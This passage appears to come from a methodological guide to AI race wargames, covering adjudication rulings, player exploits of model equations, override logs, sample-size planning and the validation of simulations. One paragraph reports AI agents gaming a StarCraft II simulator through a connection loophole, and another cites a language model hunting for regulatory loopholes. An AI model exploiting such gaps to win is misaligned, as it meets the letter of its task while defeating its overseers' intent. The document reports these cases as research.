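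Van Riper concluded that the controllers had scripted a Blue victory. Kernan denied this, but the command's own final report, which Zenko quotes, says that Red's play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, members of red teams involved in the exercise, allege in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the controllers restored the fleet several times, removed more of Red's capabilities each time, and promised to note the earlier runs in the analysis but never did.

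All these witnesses had a stake in the dispute, but they agree on most of the facts. Restoring the fleet was legitimate exercise control, because the live troops had only one chance to train. The attack had already produced a useful finding. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, told the Department of Defense briefing that a new intelligence tool had failed to warn Blue's staff. But Anderson and Dilegge say the deputy commander went on to claim that the exercise had validated the concepts. Blue's later successes couldn't support that claim, because the controllers were deciding the results.

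A smaller version of this problem arises if one team wins an AI race game on turn 2 and the guests have booked the whole afternoon. The facilitator can record the win as a completed run, restore the state saved before the decisive move, and play on as a second run with its own label.

### Players who exploit the equations

Players who learn the equations can also damage a game by exploiting them. In the invented example, research grows with the square root of compute, so a company that puts all 4 of its units of compute into research does 2 units of research per turn. If it splits into two subsidiaries that have 2 units of compute each and share their results, each does 1.41 units of research, or 2.83 together. The split raises the company's research by 41 per cent without any new chips or staff, and splitting into four subsidiaries would double the original amount.

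The same formula penalises mergers. If a government nationalised and merged the leader and the follower in turn 1, the new company could do 2.56 units of research, whereas the two companies could do 3.60 if they stayed separate and shared everything. A team that noticed this might argue against nationalisation because of an artefact of the spreadsheet.

AI agents find such gaps too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents learning to fight in a simulation built on the computer game StarCraft II. They learned to run outside the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently for them. The trick depended on the connection between the simulator and the game, and had no value as a battle tactic.

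An exploit can happen without anyone intending it. According to Van Riper's report, Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors of one type than would have been available in 2007, even if the first fifty had arrived a year early. The report therefore warns against drawing any conclusion from the success of Blue's missile defence.

But some loopholes in a game also exist in the real world. If the game cuts every order by the same proportion when chips are short, a company that orders 300 while its rival orders 100 gets three-quarters of the supply. Real buyers also pad their orders in a shortage, so this may be a fair move. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had a language model look for profitable gaps in earlier versions of real regulations, and checked whether it found the gap that an amendment later closed. A facilitator who voided every move that exploited a rule would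 also void behaviour that governments need to anticipate.

To tell a software flaw from a strategic insight, the facilitator can ask the team to explain the move without mentioning the spreadsheet. A team could explain ordering extra chips so that its rival would get fewer, since people do this outside the game, but it could not explain why dividing a company on paper would make its researchers more productive.

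A stronger check is to change the suspect formula and run the turn again. For example, if research grew in direct proportion to compute, splitting the company would gain nothing, but seizing a rival's data centres would still help.

Millennium Challenge had a check of this sort. After Red's attack, a technical examination found that a fault in the linked simulations had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and reassessed the damage. Only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, survived, so the fault explained little of the result. However, the reassessment left the fleet close to the shore, so it doesn't show what would have happened to a fleet over the horizon.

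Some cases will remain doubtful. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on engineering work, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose, and records ambiguous cases separately. A facilitator could apply the same rule to the teams' written orders to avoid an argument about what the players were thinking.

### Whether players should see the model

If players can read the equations, a data-centre specialist can object that seized chips are useless without their operators, but another player can find the trick with subsidiaries. Hiding the equations prevents most exploits, but players can't challenge an assumption they have never seen, and they may trust the results too much. The Mosaic players, for example, credited the Controller with features it didn't have.

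One compromise is to show players the equations but hide the coefficients. The teams would know that safety research lowers accident risk but, like real companies, they wouldn't know by how much. The program could draw new coefficients from the designer's range for each session, so that people who had played before would have little advantage.

Hiding the model's numbers doesn't stop players from exploiting the form of its equations. If returns to compute diminish, for example, a team gains by splitting its company, whatever the exact figures. The designer should therefore hold a trial session in which players can see the full model, and reward anyone who finds an exploit. Students can have the full model from the start, since an exploit does little harm in a teaching game if the class then works out why it worked. In other games, the facilitator can release the numbers afterwards and invite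 objections.

Players should know the limits on their moves even if they don't know the equations. Kernan said that Van Riper had wanted no information beyond Red's own role, and so didn't know about some of the deadlines for the live forces. Van Riper might still have objected to the rulings if he had known, but the argument could have taken place before the exercise instead of in the press.

### The override log

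*Thumb on the scale* cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who regards adjudicators as the dominant players in a game because they control the reality that everyone else sees. He recommends analysing their behaviour like that of the other players, which requires a record of it. The log should include moves that the facilitator forbade or mapped, as well as overrides. These entries come from one possible session of the invented example.

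| Turn and move | Model result | Ruling | Reason | Effect on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The follower gets half of the leader's compute seized | With a full transfer, the follower deploys on turn 3 | The leader loses 2.5 units and the follower gains none | The leader locked the machines remotely | The follower deploys on turn 4 instead of 3 |
| 2. The leader splits into two subsidiaries | Research rises by 41 per cent, and the leader deploys on turn 4 | Treat them as one company | The gain comes only from the square root | The leader deploys on turn 5 instead of 4 |
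| 3. The leader's government threatens a nuclear strike | None | Forbidden | The briefing excluded nuclear war | Unknown; the follower might have made concessions |

An analyst fills in the last column by running the saved game twice, once with the model's result and once with the ruling, while keeping the teams' later sheets the same. The answer is only approximate, because the players would have reacted to a different result. The facilitator should write down the reason for the ruling at the time, since it is easy to think of a better one later.

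Another column, based on Van Riper's report, could rate how much each ruling affects the question being studied. The report rates how much most of the constraints would affect the assessment of the concepts, from minor to very significant. A ministry studying inspections might find that a ruling on nuclear threats, though argued at length, had little effect on its question.

The override rate is the share of the model's results that the facilitator changed. When it is high, the game is close to free role-play, and its results depend mainly on the facilitator, however detailed the equations are. If most of the reasons logged for these changes concern the same missing relation, the designer should add it. If the reasons have little in common, the teams are playing a different game from the one the designer modelled, and role-play may suit them better. A low rate can mean that the model covered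 the important moves, but it can also mean that the facilitator deferred to the program or forbade unusual moves.

One override can also matter more than ten others. *Thumb on the scale* describes an experiment in which one finding depended on 190 rulings and appeared in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run. Another finding depended on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed whenever the same judge ran again. Totals can also mislead. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. The report on an AI race game should therefore state which rulings each conclusion depends on and which side each ruling helped. At Millennium Challenge, most of the rulings that Van Riper lists helped Blue.

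## Planning comparisons and the number of games

Suppose the ministry runs one AI race game with inspectors, and both companies keep spending on safety to the end. The inspectors may have caused this, but there are other possible explanations. The American team may have happened to include two cautious people, an error in an intelligence report may have made the Chinese company look harmless, or the facilitator may have blocked a theft that would have started a race. To tell which explanation is right, the ministry would have to see the same people play the same game without inspectors, but they would no longer be playing it for the first time.

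This problem is easy to overlook after a vivid game, because the players leave with a convincing explanation of the outcome. That explanation is worth testing, but they did not see how the game would have gone with a different draw or ruling.

A second game doesn't help much if it differs from the first in several ways. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists created political-military simulations called the Cold War Games. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) attributes the difference between the game models to the realism of the social scientists' version, which engaged the players' emotions. But the players were different too, and the mathematicians might have launched in either version. Splitting each group between the two versions would have separated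 these explanations.

### Counting games, not players

Ten games with eight players each involve 80 people but produce only ten endings. People in the same game hear the same threats and live with the same rulings, and once one team starts to race, the others often follow. A standard formula shows how much information is lost:

equivalent number of independent people = players / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

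Here *m* is the number of players per game and *r* is the correlation between players in the same game. If *r* is 0.5, the 80 players count as about 18 independent players. If the outcome describes the whole game, such as whether it ended in a race, *r* is 1 and the 80 players count as ten.

Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis of their two-player race experiment covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. But they calculated the margins of error from the 172 pairs, because each player was reacting to the other.

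Teams that never interact can each count as a separate game. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a crisis game in which each team played the cabinet of an imaginary state. According to the archive record for Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, the game was one-sided, with two moves and no adjudication. Each of the 115 teams therefore played a separate game. An AI race game could do the same by giving each human team programmed rivals. The people who would fill four seats in one game could then play four games, but there would be no bargaining between human teams.

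### Three useful comparisons

The designer can compare human teams with programmed ones while keeping the core model the same. Since the equations don't change, any systematic difference in results comes from how the teams make decisions. Bremer made this kind of comparison by replacing the human players of the Inter-Nation Simulation with a program called SIPER.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's more recent experiment, unsafe development moved a player ahead faster but increased that player's own risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers also modelled a population of four simple strategies under the same rules. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that, at the model's main setting, unsafe play falls from 98 per cent to 2 per cent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent. It did not fall detectably among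 the human players. The simple strategies at that setting therefore did not fully capture how people behaved, even though the researchers had chosen them after seeing the human data. A version with much more random behaviour fitted the human data better. People will differ from any single program in some way, so comparing them with several programs to see which comes closest is more informative.

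The same players can also use two different core models, which shows how far a result depends on the equations. For instance, the first deployment might end the race in one model but not in the other. Half the groups should start with each model, because otherwise the analyst can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of practice. The analyst can also feed the sheets from a group's first game into the other model. If the ending changes, the equations are responsible, because the sheets are the same. Any further change when the group plays the second model comes from the players' reactions, practice or chance.

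Most sponsors will want a comparison that changes one policy or piece of information, with the same core model and new players in each arm. For example, it can show whether inspectors change what teams do within the game, as long as the inspectors are the only difference between the arms. If the briefing for the arm with inspectors mentions safety five times and the other briefing never does, the briefing may have caused the change. To keep the arms similar, the control arm could have officials who inspect something irrelevant, such as tax records.

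A larger study can test two changes together. Schneider and colleagues varied whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. They assigned teams at random to the four combinations, so every team helped answer both questions. Fear about their own vulnerability did not give teams an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The ability to hack the rival was more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident and encouraged aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. An AI race game could vary inspectors and export controls in the same way, but testing whether one policy changes the effect of the other would take many more teams.

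### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose that 30 per cent of games end in a race when companies can see each other's safety budgets, and 60 per cent do when they can't. The designer wants 80 per cent power, which means that the study would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. Testing at the 5 per cent level means that, if there were no real difference, the study would wrongly report one about one time in twenty. The usual approximation is:

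games in each arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With *p*₁ at 0.3 and *p*₂ at 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 40 games in each arm. A stricter test designed for small samples needs nearly 50.

| Games that end in a race | Games needed in each arm |
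|---|---|
| 30% against 40% | About 350 |
| 30% against 50% | About 90 |
| 30% against 60% | About 40 |
| 30% against 70% | About 20 |

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran 43 games in about four years. At that pace, a comparison with two arms of 40 games each would take more than seven years. With eight to twelve players per game, it would need between 640 and 960 people. If the facilitators had divided their 43 games into two equal arms, they could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 70 per cent.

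Ten games in each arm, the number the ministry had in mind, would give less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent in the share of games that end in a race. If that share were 45 per cent with or without inspectors, the two sets of ten would still differ by three games or more about one time in four, and the difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of the inspectors.

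Some designs need fewer human games. A computer can run the programmed arm thousands of times and estimate its rate almost exactly, so comparing it with human teams takes only about 20 human games. If the same groups play both core models, differences between groups partly cancel out. In the best case, where every group that races under the first model also races under the second, about 24 groups playing twice would be enough.

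The designer can also measure the average safety share in each game, which is more informative than whether a race happened. If inspectors raise that average from 0.15 to 0.25, and it typically varies by 0.10 between games, about 16 games in each arm are enough. The analyst still has to use one average per game.

### What experimental wargames have found

International relations scholars increasingly use wargames for research, either running original games or studying the records of old ones, but they have had little guidance on the method, according to *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022). Old records are a poor source of comparisons. Such games almost never repeat the same scenario and starting conditions, according to *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022), which includes a tabletop exercise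 about an AI arms race among its examples of the traditional approach.

Letchford and colleagues' alternative is an experimental wargame. The researchers assign players to conditions at random, change one thing at a time, repeat the game often and record the moves automatically. They found that making the game realistic conflicted with keeping it simple enough to identify causes.

They built SIGNAL on these principles. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used the online version to test whether specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Three players, each running an imaginary country alone from a web browser, compete over five rounds for resources, infrastructure and territory. Two have nuclear weapons. In 209 control games, those two had only high-yield weapons. In 216 treatment games, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure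 with an electromagnetic pulse. Fixed rules settle every move, so SIGNAL is closer to a hybrid game than most wargames.

The specialised weapons made almost no difference. The published estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games in both arms. A study of this size would probably have detected a rise to 84 per cent, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Players knew that nobody could retaliate after the fifth and final round. When Reddie and Goldblum left out that round, the estimated increase in the odds of nuclear use went from 2 to 24 per cent, which was still not statistically significant.

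Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a survey with scenarios based on the game. In the survey, the specialised weapons raised the share of people who recommended a nuclear option from about 33 to 64 per cent. The effect was smaller and no longer significant when only each person's top recommendation counted. Nobody knows whether the survey or the game is closer to a real crisis, but asking people whether they would cut safety spending may give a different answer from putting them in an AI race game.

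The SIGNAL results also show how counting players instead of games can mislead. The estimated effect is the same whether the analysis is by game or by player, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.218 to 0.154. Entering each game's outcome twice, once for each nuclear-armed player, would produce exactly this drop, and the statistic for how well the model fits also doubles. The analysis by player therefore looks more precise without containing more information. Neither result was significant, so the difference did not change the conclusion.

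### Small samples and missing controls

Few wargames come near these numbers. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reviewed games whose designers call them analytic. They found that most had not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or included enough control games. They accept that limited resources are a constraint, but doubt that even a well-funded programme could run enough human games to account for every difference in players, adjudicators and game structure.

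League and Dawson acknowledge that their own experiment has the same weakness. They put language models in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states avoided war, and did so again when one side received tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objectives in a game cause escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their setup also differed in two ways from an earlier study in which nuclear use was nearly universal. Their players began without set goals, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson can't tell which difference mattered.

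An AI race game has the same problem if its role sheets tell companies to finish first. Before testing a policy, the designer could run a few games with that instruction and a few without it. If the instruction alone causes most of the races, a policy may appear to fail only because it didn't overcome the instruction.

### Choosing players and facilitators

Sponsors usually want expert players, but there is little evidence that games need them. Meeker and Shure (1968), in *Updating Some Ground Rules for Man-Machine Simulation*, thought that the belief that experts are needed rested as much on intuition as on demonstrated fact. SIGNAL used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, including workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Reddie and Goldblum found negligible differences in overall nuclear use between games with more and fewer players who had a degree, knowledge of nuclear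 issues or experience in national security. However, players used high-yield weapons more in games with more people from national security. Online workers who once had security jobs are also poor substitutes for cabinet ministers.

Experts matter most when the question depends on what they know, such as how a ministry would respond to a stolen AI system. For a question about whether people race when they fall behind, the designer could run the full comparison with students or online players and then a few games in each arm with officials. A few games with officials can't confirm the effect, but they might show that officials understand the choice differently from the other players. If both kinds of player take part in the main study, the designer should randomise each group separately so that officials don't end up mostly in one arm.

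Repeat players reduce the amount of independent evidence. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of a cooperative card game, one comparison drew on 580 games and more than 150 people. When the analysis grouped the results by person, they provided only as much evidence as about six equal, independent groups. People who return to an AI race game also know its tricks and remember who broke a treaty last time. The simplest rule is to let each person play once. If that isn't possible, the analyst should record how many times each person has played and treat games that share players as related.

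Facilitators need random assignment as well. If four facilitators each run 20 games, ten in each arm and in random order, a stern facilitator affects both arms about equally. Facilitators improve with practice, so running all the control games first would make the later arm look different. Letchford and colleagues also recommend limiting contact between experimenters and players, who may pick up what the experimenters expect. In an AI race game, someone who doesn't know the hypothesis could deliver the briefing, and facilitators could rule on moves from written orders without knowing which arm they came from.

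### Writing predictions down in advance

Before the first game, the designer should publish or deposit a short plan defining what counts as a race and stating how many games there will be, which games the analyst will exclude and how overrides will affect the count. "A company spends less than a tenth of its effort on safety in two consecutive turns" is a definition that two analysts can apply in the same way. Without such a definition, an analyst who knows which games had inspectors can easily see a race in the games that had none.

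Analysts need to set the number of games in advance because early results can tempt them to stop too soon. An analyst who checks the results after every 20 per cent of the planned games, and stops at the first significant difference, raises the chance of a false finding from 5 to about 14 per cent.

Detailed records create more opportunities for such mistakes. Meeker and Shure argued that repeating a complex game is too expensive, and its results too variable, to establish causes without other evidence. They wanted computers to record much more about each game, including players' intentions as they made decisions. Their own experiments collected as many as 1,000 items per person. That gives about half a million pairs of items, of which some 25,000 would appear related at the 5 per cent level even if none were. The records are still valuable for helping researchers find out why a result occurred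 and choose what to test next.

Fernández Domingos and Han recorded in advance their prediction that people would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, so it was clear that the prediction had failed. They report that they added the 10 per cent arm only after seeing the first results. Their best-known findings, about falling behind and copying an opponent's unsafe choices, came from exploratory analysis, so a new experiment should test them as predictions.

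Their results also depended on the method of analysis. A player's own previous choice strongly predicted the next one in the planned analysis, but had no reliable effect in the main analysis they eventually reported.

### Shorter games and language-model players

Short online games are the most practical way to reach 40 games in each arm. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through a website and completed 173 games, but only 340 of those people finished. Some failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or never found an opponent, and others lost their opponent partway through. Larger games are more likely to lose a player. If each player has a 5 per cent chance of leaving, about 90 per cent of two-player games will keep all their players, but only 66 per cent of eight-player games will. Excluding the games that lose players can also bias the comparison if people are more likely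 to leave one arm, perhaps because they are losing.

A short game must leave out much of what makes a hybrid game interesting. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that SIGNAL lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar offers. Its players also decide alone, and Reddie and Goldblum list as an open question whether teams would decide differently. An AI race designer could use a short online game to test one decision, such as whether to keep up safety work after a worrying intelligence report, and reserve the full game for studying how teams argue about it.

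Language models could supply far larger samples. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a dispute over Greenland, has an archive of 3,615 games played by such models. These games can help a designer find broken rules or choose which conditions to test with people, but they are evidence about language models, not about human behaviour, as Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Pham and colleagues compared models with people in Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, while the averages for seven models ranged from 17 to 83 per cent. One model, GPT-5.4-nano, came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but with a different mix of strategies. The human players showed all eleven of the common patterns of play that the researchers identified, whereas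 every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Running more games with one model would measure that model more precisely but wouldn't make it a better guide to people, because every copy has the same biases, as League and Dawson point out.

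## Judging whether the game has tested its model

Suppose the ministry runs 40 games with inspectors and 40 without, and the companies that face inspectors spend clearly more on safety. The ministry has then learned something about how people behave in its game, but not whether the accident equation is correct. The equation would have produced the same figures whatever the truth about AI, so running more games wouldn't test it.

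A race model contains claims about technology, such as how far safety research reduces accident risk, and assumptions about how the competitors choose. Its list of possible moves also implies that any move left out wouldn't matter, although designers seldom write this claim down. Playing the game can't confirm the claims about technology, but it can contradict the behavioural assumptions and show that the list of moves is incomplete.

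### What play can contradict

In the invented two-team example, the reckless follower deploys with a 75 per cent risk of an accident. If 100 human teams deploy at that risk, about 75 will have an accident, but this shows only that the game's random-number generator works. If 40 do, the designer should look for a bug. The sessions would produce the same results whether the true risk of building AI in that way was 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

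Players sometimes bring outside knowledge that bears on an equation in the model. An engineer may explain why safety research transfers poorly from one system to another, and the designer should take that seriously. But this evidence comes from the engineer's knowledge rather than the game's outcome, and the designer could have obtained it by sending the engineer the equation. The game may still help, since a player who has just lost because of an equation will read it more carefully than usual.

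A behavioural assumption is easier to test because players are free to depart from it. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of µ/(*e* × *n*), where µ is the importance of capability, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 1, they should choose 0.5. Suppose the human teams average 0.8. A defender of the model can explain this apparent failure by saying that the players were less hostile than expected, since an enmity of 0.625 gives exactly 0.8. Any average from 0.5 to 1 can be matched by some enmity in the same range. If the designer estimates enmity from the results, the model will therefore pass almost whatever the players do.

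One remedy is to measure enmity before play. If a questionnaire gives a value of 0.6, the model predicts a safety level of 0.83, and an average of 0.5 would be evidence against the model. Another is to test a prediction that doesn't depend on enmity. Going from two teams to four should halve the safety level at any enmity, as long as the level with two teams was below the maximum. Players who chose 0.8 with two teams should choose 0.4 with four, and if they still choose 0.8, the formula doesn't fit their choices at any value of enmity.

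Even a clear failure of the model applies only to the people who played. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, a RAND paper on games as a forecasting method, sees little reason to make the considerable leap from individuals in a game to institutions that nobody observed. The paper quotes the defence analyst Andrew Marshall, who thought it a serious error to assume that military organisations have consistent objectives and spend their money nearly optimally to achieve them. Five people who agree on a budget in ten minutes probably behave more like a single decision-maker than does an AI company with thousands of staff, a board and several rival research groups.

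The claim that the model's list of moves is complete is the easiest to refute, because one good counterexample is enough and the designer doesn't need 40 games in each arm. If a single team seizes data centres in a third country, and people who know the subject agree that a government could do this, then a model that doesn't include locations is incomplete.

The absence of surprises is much weaker evidence. If players would think of a move in one game out of 20, a series of 20 games has a 36 per cent chance of never producing it. Players also share blind spots, so forty groups of European graduate students may all overlook something obvious to a Chinese official.

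### Whether a hybrid only dresses up its model

A sceptic can accept all this and still think that a hybrid game mostly makes its designers' beliefs look like findings, because the designers write those beliefs down as equations and the players then act out the consequences.

The most serious complaint, that the reasoning is circular, is correct. A bad ending can't support the equations that produced it, no matter how many people play. Players' decisions, however, are not outputs of the equations in the same way. Replaying the same sheets under a different rule, such as the one about the first deployment in the baseline runs, also shows how much of an ending came from the equations.

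A weakness of that reply is that players respond to incentives that the equations create. Coplin's *Inter-Nation Simulation and Contemporary Theories of International Relations* (1966) describes a session from November 1964 in which a nation resembling an Eastern European state suddenly left the game's equivalent of the Soviet bloc and joined the American one. The nation benefited from the switch, particularly because it raised the domestic support that the formulas calculated. The formulas left out the vested interests and habits of thought that would have stood in the way in a real government.

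Human decisions in a hybrid are therefore only partly independent of the model. But Coplin noticed that players put more effort into joining and leaving blocs than the wish to satisfy the formulas could explain. Changing the incentive would separate the two influences. If nations still form blocs when membership brings no domestic reward, the players' own motives are producing them. The designer of an AI race game could run the same test by removing the prize for finishing first.

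Another complaint is that a game borrows authority, partly from data that make its model look more empirical than it is. Benson's all-computer diplomatic game calculated each nation's power from nine kinds of statistics, including population, steel output and miles of railway and road. Krend rebuilt the program and ran it with both dummy data and real figures for 1965. The choice of data changed the starting values and the size of gains and losses, but not how the model operated. Using real statistics did not test the model's main assumption, that states act to recover lost power.

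A hybrid game also gains credibility from its players. "Senior officials played through this scenario" sounds like an endorsement of the model, but officials who spend an afternoon playing the game have not checked the model's equation. Institutions used games in this way long before Millennium Challenge 2002. Brewer cites the games that Japan's Total War Research Institute ran before the attack on Pearl Harbor as an example of how a game can bolster what an institution or a person already prefers.

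This complaint has no technical answer. A printed model with handsome graphs has the same problem, and organisers can only limit it by stating which results the players could affect. The problem matters because officials may act on what they think they have learned. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, note that people who accept a forecast may act in ways that help to fulfil or prevent it. *Global Models*, a review essay on a collection in honour of Harold Guetzkow, criticises the usual idea of validity for treating reality as constant while modellers adjust their models to fit. If ministers leave an AI race game convinced that China will cut corners, they may fund a programme that cuts corners first. The resulting race would match the model, but it would not show that the model was right when the game was played.

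The last complaint is that players come to believe the game's numbers. The Mosaic games give reason for concern, but their players were judging a tool rather than the real world. Nobody appears to have measured whether people leave an AI race game believing its coefficients. A simple test would be to have half the groups play with an accident coefficient of 2 and half with a coefficient of 8. A team doing half as much safety work as capability work would then face a 37 per cent risk in the first version and a 2 per cent risk in the second. Before and after the session, each player would estimate the chance that a real advanced AI system will cause a catastrophe. If the two sets of estimates moved apart, a number that the designer picked would have changed what players believe about real AI. The facilitator should show every group both versions before the players go home.

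### The Inter-Nation Simulation

The Inter-Nation Simulation went through something close to a full validation over more than a decade, which no AI race game has done, and it is the best available guide to what such an effort can achieve. According to Bremer, it became a family of models used for teaching, for laboratory experiments, and for testing and extending the simulation itself as a theory of international politics.

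Two features of its formulas matter for the tests. Productivity differed between nations, so each had an advantage in producing something and a reason to trade. Public satisfaction came from "validators", who represented the domestic groups that kept leaders in power, and leaders who lost their support could lose office. Leaders could weaken the validators' influence by diverting military force, but this made any revolution more likely to succeed.

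Some researchers tested these formulas directly. Richard Chadwick empirically tested five assumptions about national politics, and Robert Pendley and Charles Elder compared the rules on holding office with political theory and with data on the stability of real governments. Meeker and Shure cite both studies among the criticisms of the simulation. Such tests don't require anyone to play the game, and a designer should test the technology equations in an AI race game the same way where data exist.

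Coplin compared the simulation's assumptions with those of scholars who theorised in words. Writing formulas had forced the designers to take positions that the scholars could leave vague. For example, every nation's conversion rates implied something about economic interdependence, while few theorists had asked whether leaders' ideas about interdependence affected their political decisions. But Coplin warned that disagreement between the two groups didn't show that the simulation was invalid, because the scholars could be wrong. Similarly, if ten experts review the equations in an AI race game and agree with them, that shows the equations are conventional but not necessarily correct.

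#### The spread of nuclear weapons

*Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody, 1963) used the simulation to study a future that nobody had observed. In 17 runs, the world began with two blocs, each led by a nuclear power, and more nations acquired nuclear weapons partway through. The blocs became less cohesive after the weapons spread.

The players decided whom to trust and whom to follow, so the result was not simply an assumption built into a formula. The series was also much larger than most AI race games can manage. However, comparing the earlier and later parts of a run can't by itself separate the effect of the weapons from the effect of time, because alliances among players may loosen anyway as they get to know one another. A more fundamental problem is that there was no world with many nuclear powers to compare the result with. Designers of an AI race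 game face the same problem, and can only check the simulation against something that has already happened and hope that the check carries over.

#### Trying to reproduce 1914

Hermann and Hermann (1967) made such a check in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*. They ran the simulation twice at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961, with students playing the leaders of five of the powers of 1914. The players received a disguised history, disguised diplomatic messages, statements of policy and sketches of the people they represented.

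The researchers chose which historical figures to include in the simulation by their actual influence. France's acting foreign minister in July 1914 was the minister of justice, a novice in foreign affairs, so they included Philippe Berthelot, the official he relied on. They drew the figures' personality traits from written sources but didn't check whether two readers would find the same traits, and they regarded the results as tentative.

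Disguising the events of 1914 mattered because players who recognised them would know how they ended. The disguise worked only partly. Given a list of historical events, most players ticked several as resembling the simulation, so it was unclear whether they saw more of 1914 in it than of Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. Near the end of one run, a messenger apparently suggested the parallel with the First World War to several players. An AI race game can't disguise its subject. Most of its players will have read predictions about how the race ends, and some may act them out.

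Hermann and Hermann described their two runs as enough only to illustrate what a larger programme might do, and their work as mainly an examination of a way to evaluate simulations. They hesitated to publish it, but did so because other writers had already discussed the runs and copies of the original navy report had run out. The historical side of the comparison was also uncertain. One of their statistical results for 1914 was significant for the five powers, but an earlier test of the same kind that included Serbia was not.

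Thorson later raised the deeper objection that reproducing a historical event is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid simulation. Suppose the chance of war in the summer of 1914 was 30 per cent. If run twice, a perfect simulation would produce no war in either run 49 per cent of the time, and war in both only 9 per cent. A bad simulation that always ended in war would match history every time. More runs would show how often the simulation produces war, but the summer of 1914 happened only once, so nobody can find out how often it should.

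The same reasoning applies to any AI race game whose organisers point to a prediction that came true. The pace of Intelligence Rising proved unexpectedly realistic, which reflects well on its designers as forecasters, but one accurate prediction can't show that the rules behind it were right.

#### Patterns instead of events

One way around Thorson's objection is to compare patterns across many nations, since there have been more nations than world wars. In *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction*, Nardin and Cutler (1969) used correlation coefficients to measure how strongly various features of the nations' interactions were related. These coefficients run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. They first compared one series of runs with another, then compared the combined runs with data from the real international system.

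| Comparison | Pairs compared | Differences of 0.20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| One series of runs with another | 21 | 2 |
| The simulation with the real world | 21 | 10 |

The simulation therefore gave consistent results, but in nearly half the comparisons those results consistently differed from the real world. If Nardin and Cutler had looked only at repeated runs, they would have concluded that the results were solid. An AI race team that reports the same pattern in 43 games has shown the kind of consistency in the table's first row, but has not begun to address the second row.

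All ten differences went the same way: the relationships were strong in the real data and weak in the simulation, so the game failed to reproduce connections that existed. The ten differences may come from fewer than ten separate faults. The researchers' earlier version of the work used seven variables, which make 21 pairs. For any two of those variables, 11 pairs include at least one of them, so two badly represented variables could account for all ten differences. Random behaviour by inexperienced players would also weaken correlations, and in every series. Nardin and Cutler then looked for the variables responsible so that the model could be revised, which is more useful than concluding that the simulation is half right.

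#### SIPER: the people removed

Neither study could show whether the mismatches came from the formulas or the players. Bremer's SIPER (Simulated International Processer) helps separate the two because it changed only the players and kept the basic formulas. Bremer ran 24 simulated worlds of five nations each and examined how three national attributes related to 14 kinds of behaviour. This was the comparison in which SIPER did better, by about two-thirds to just under half.

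Since the human and computer versions shared much of their machinery, some of the human version's errors probably came from its players. Meeker and Shure report that these players were often students, whom critics thought naive and perhaps driven by the wrong motives. But the comparison somewhat favored the program, because Bremer wrote its rules after years of experience with the simulation, including running it in classes, and could draw on the earlier validation studies. A program written with knowledge of its predecessor's errors ought to do better, so the fairest comparison would use evidence that played no part in writing it.

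The figures also need to be compared with a standard. If each relationship could only be positive or negative, guessing would match half of them, so the human version would have done no better than chance. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson point out that chance isn't always the relevant comparison. A modest fit may be enough to support a scholar's theory about alliances, but a government deciding whether to sign an arms treaty needs a far more accurate estimate of how many missiles the other side could build in secret.

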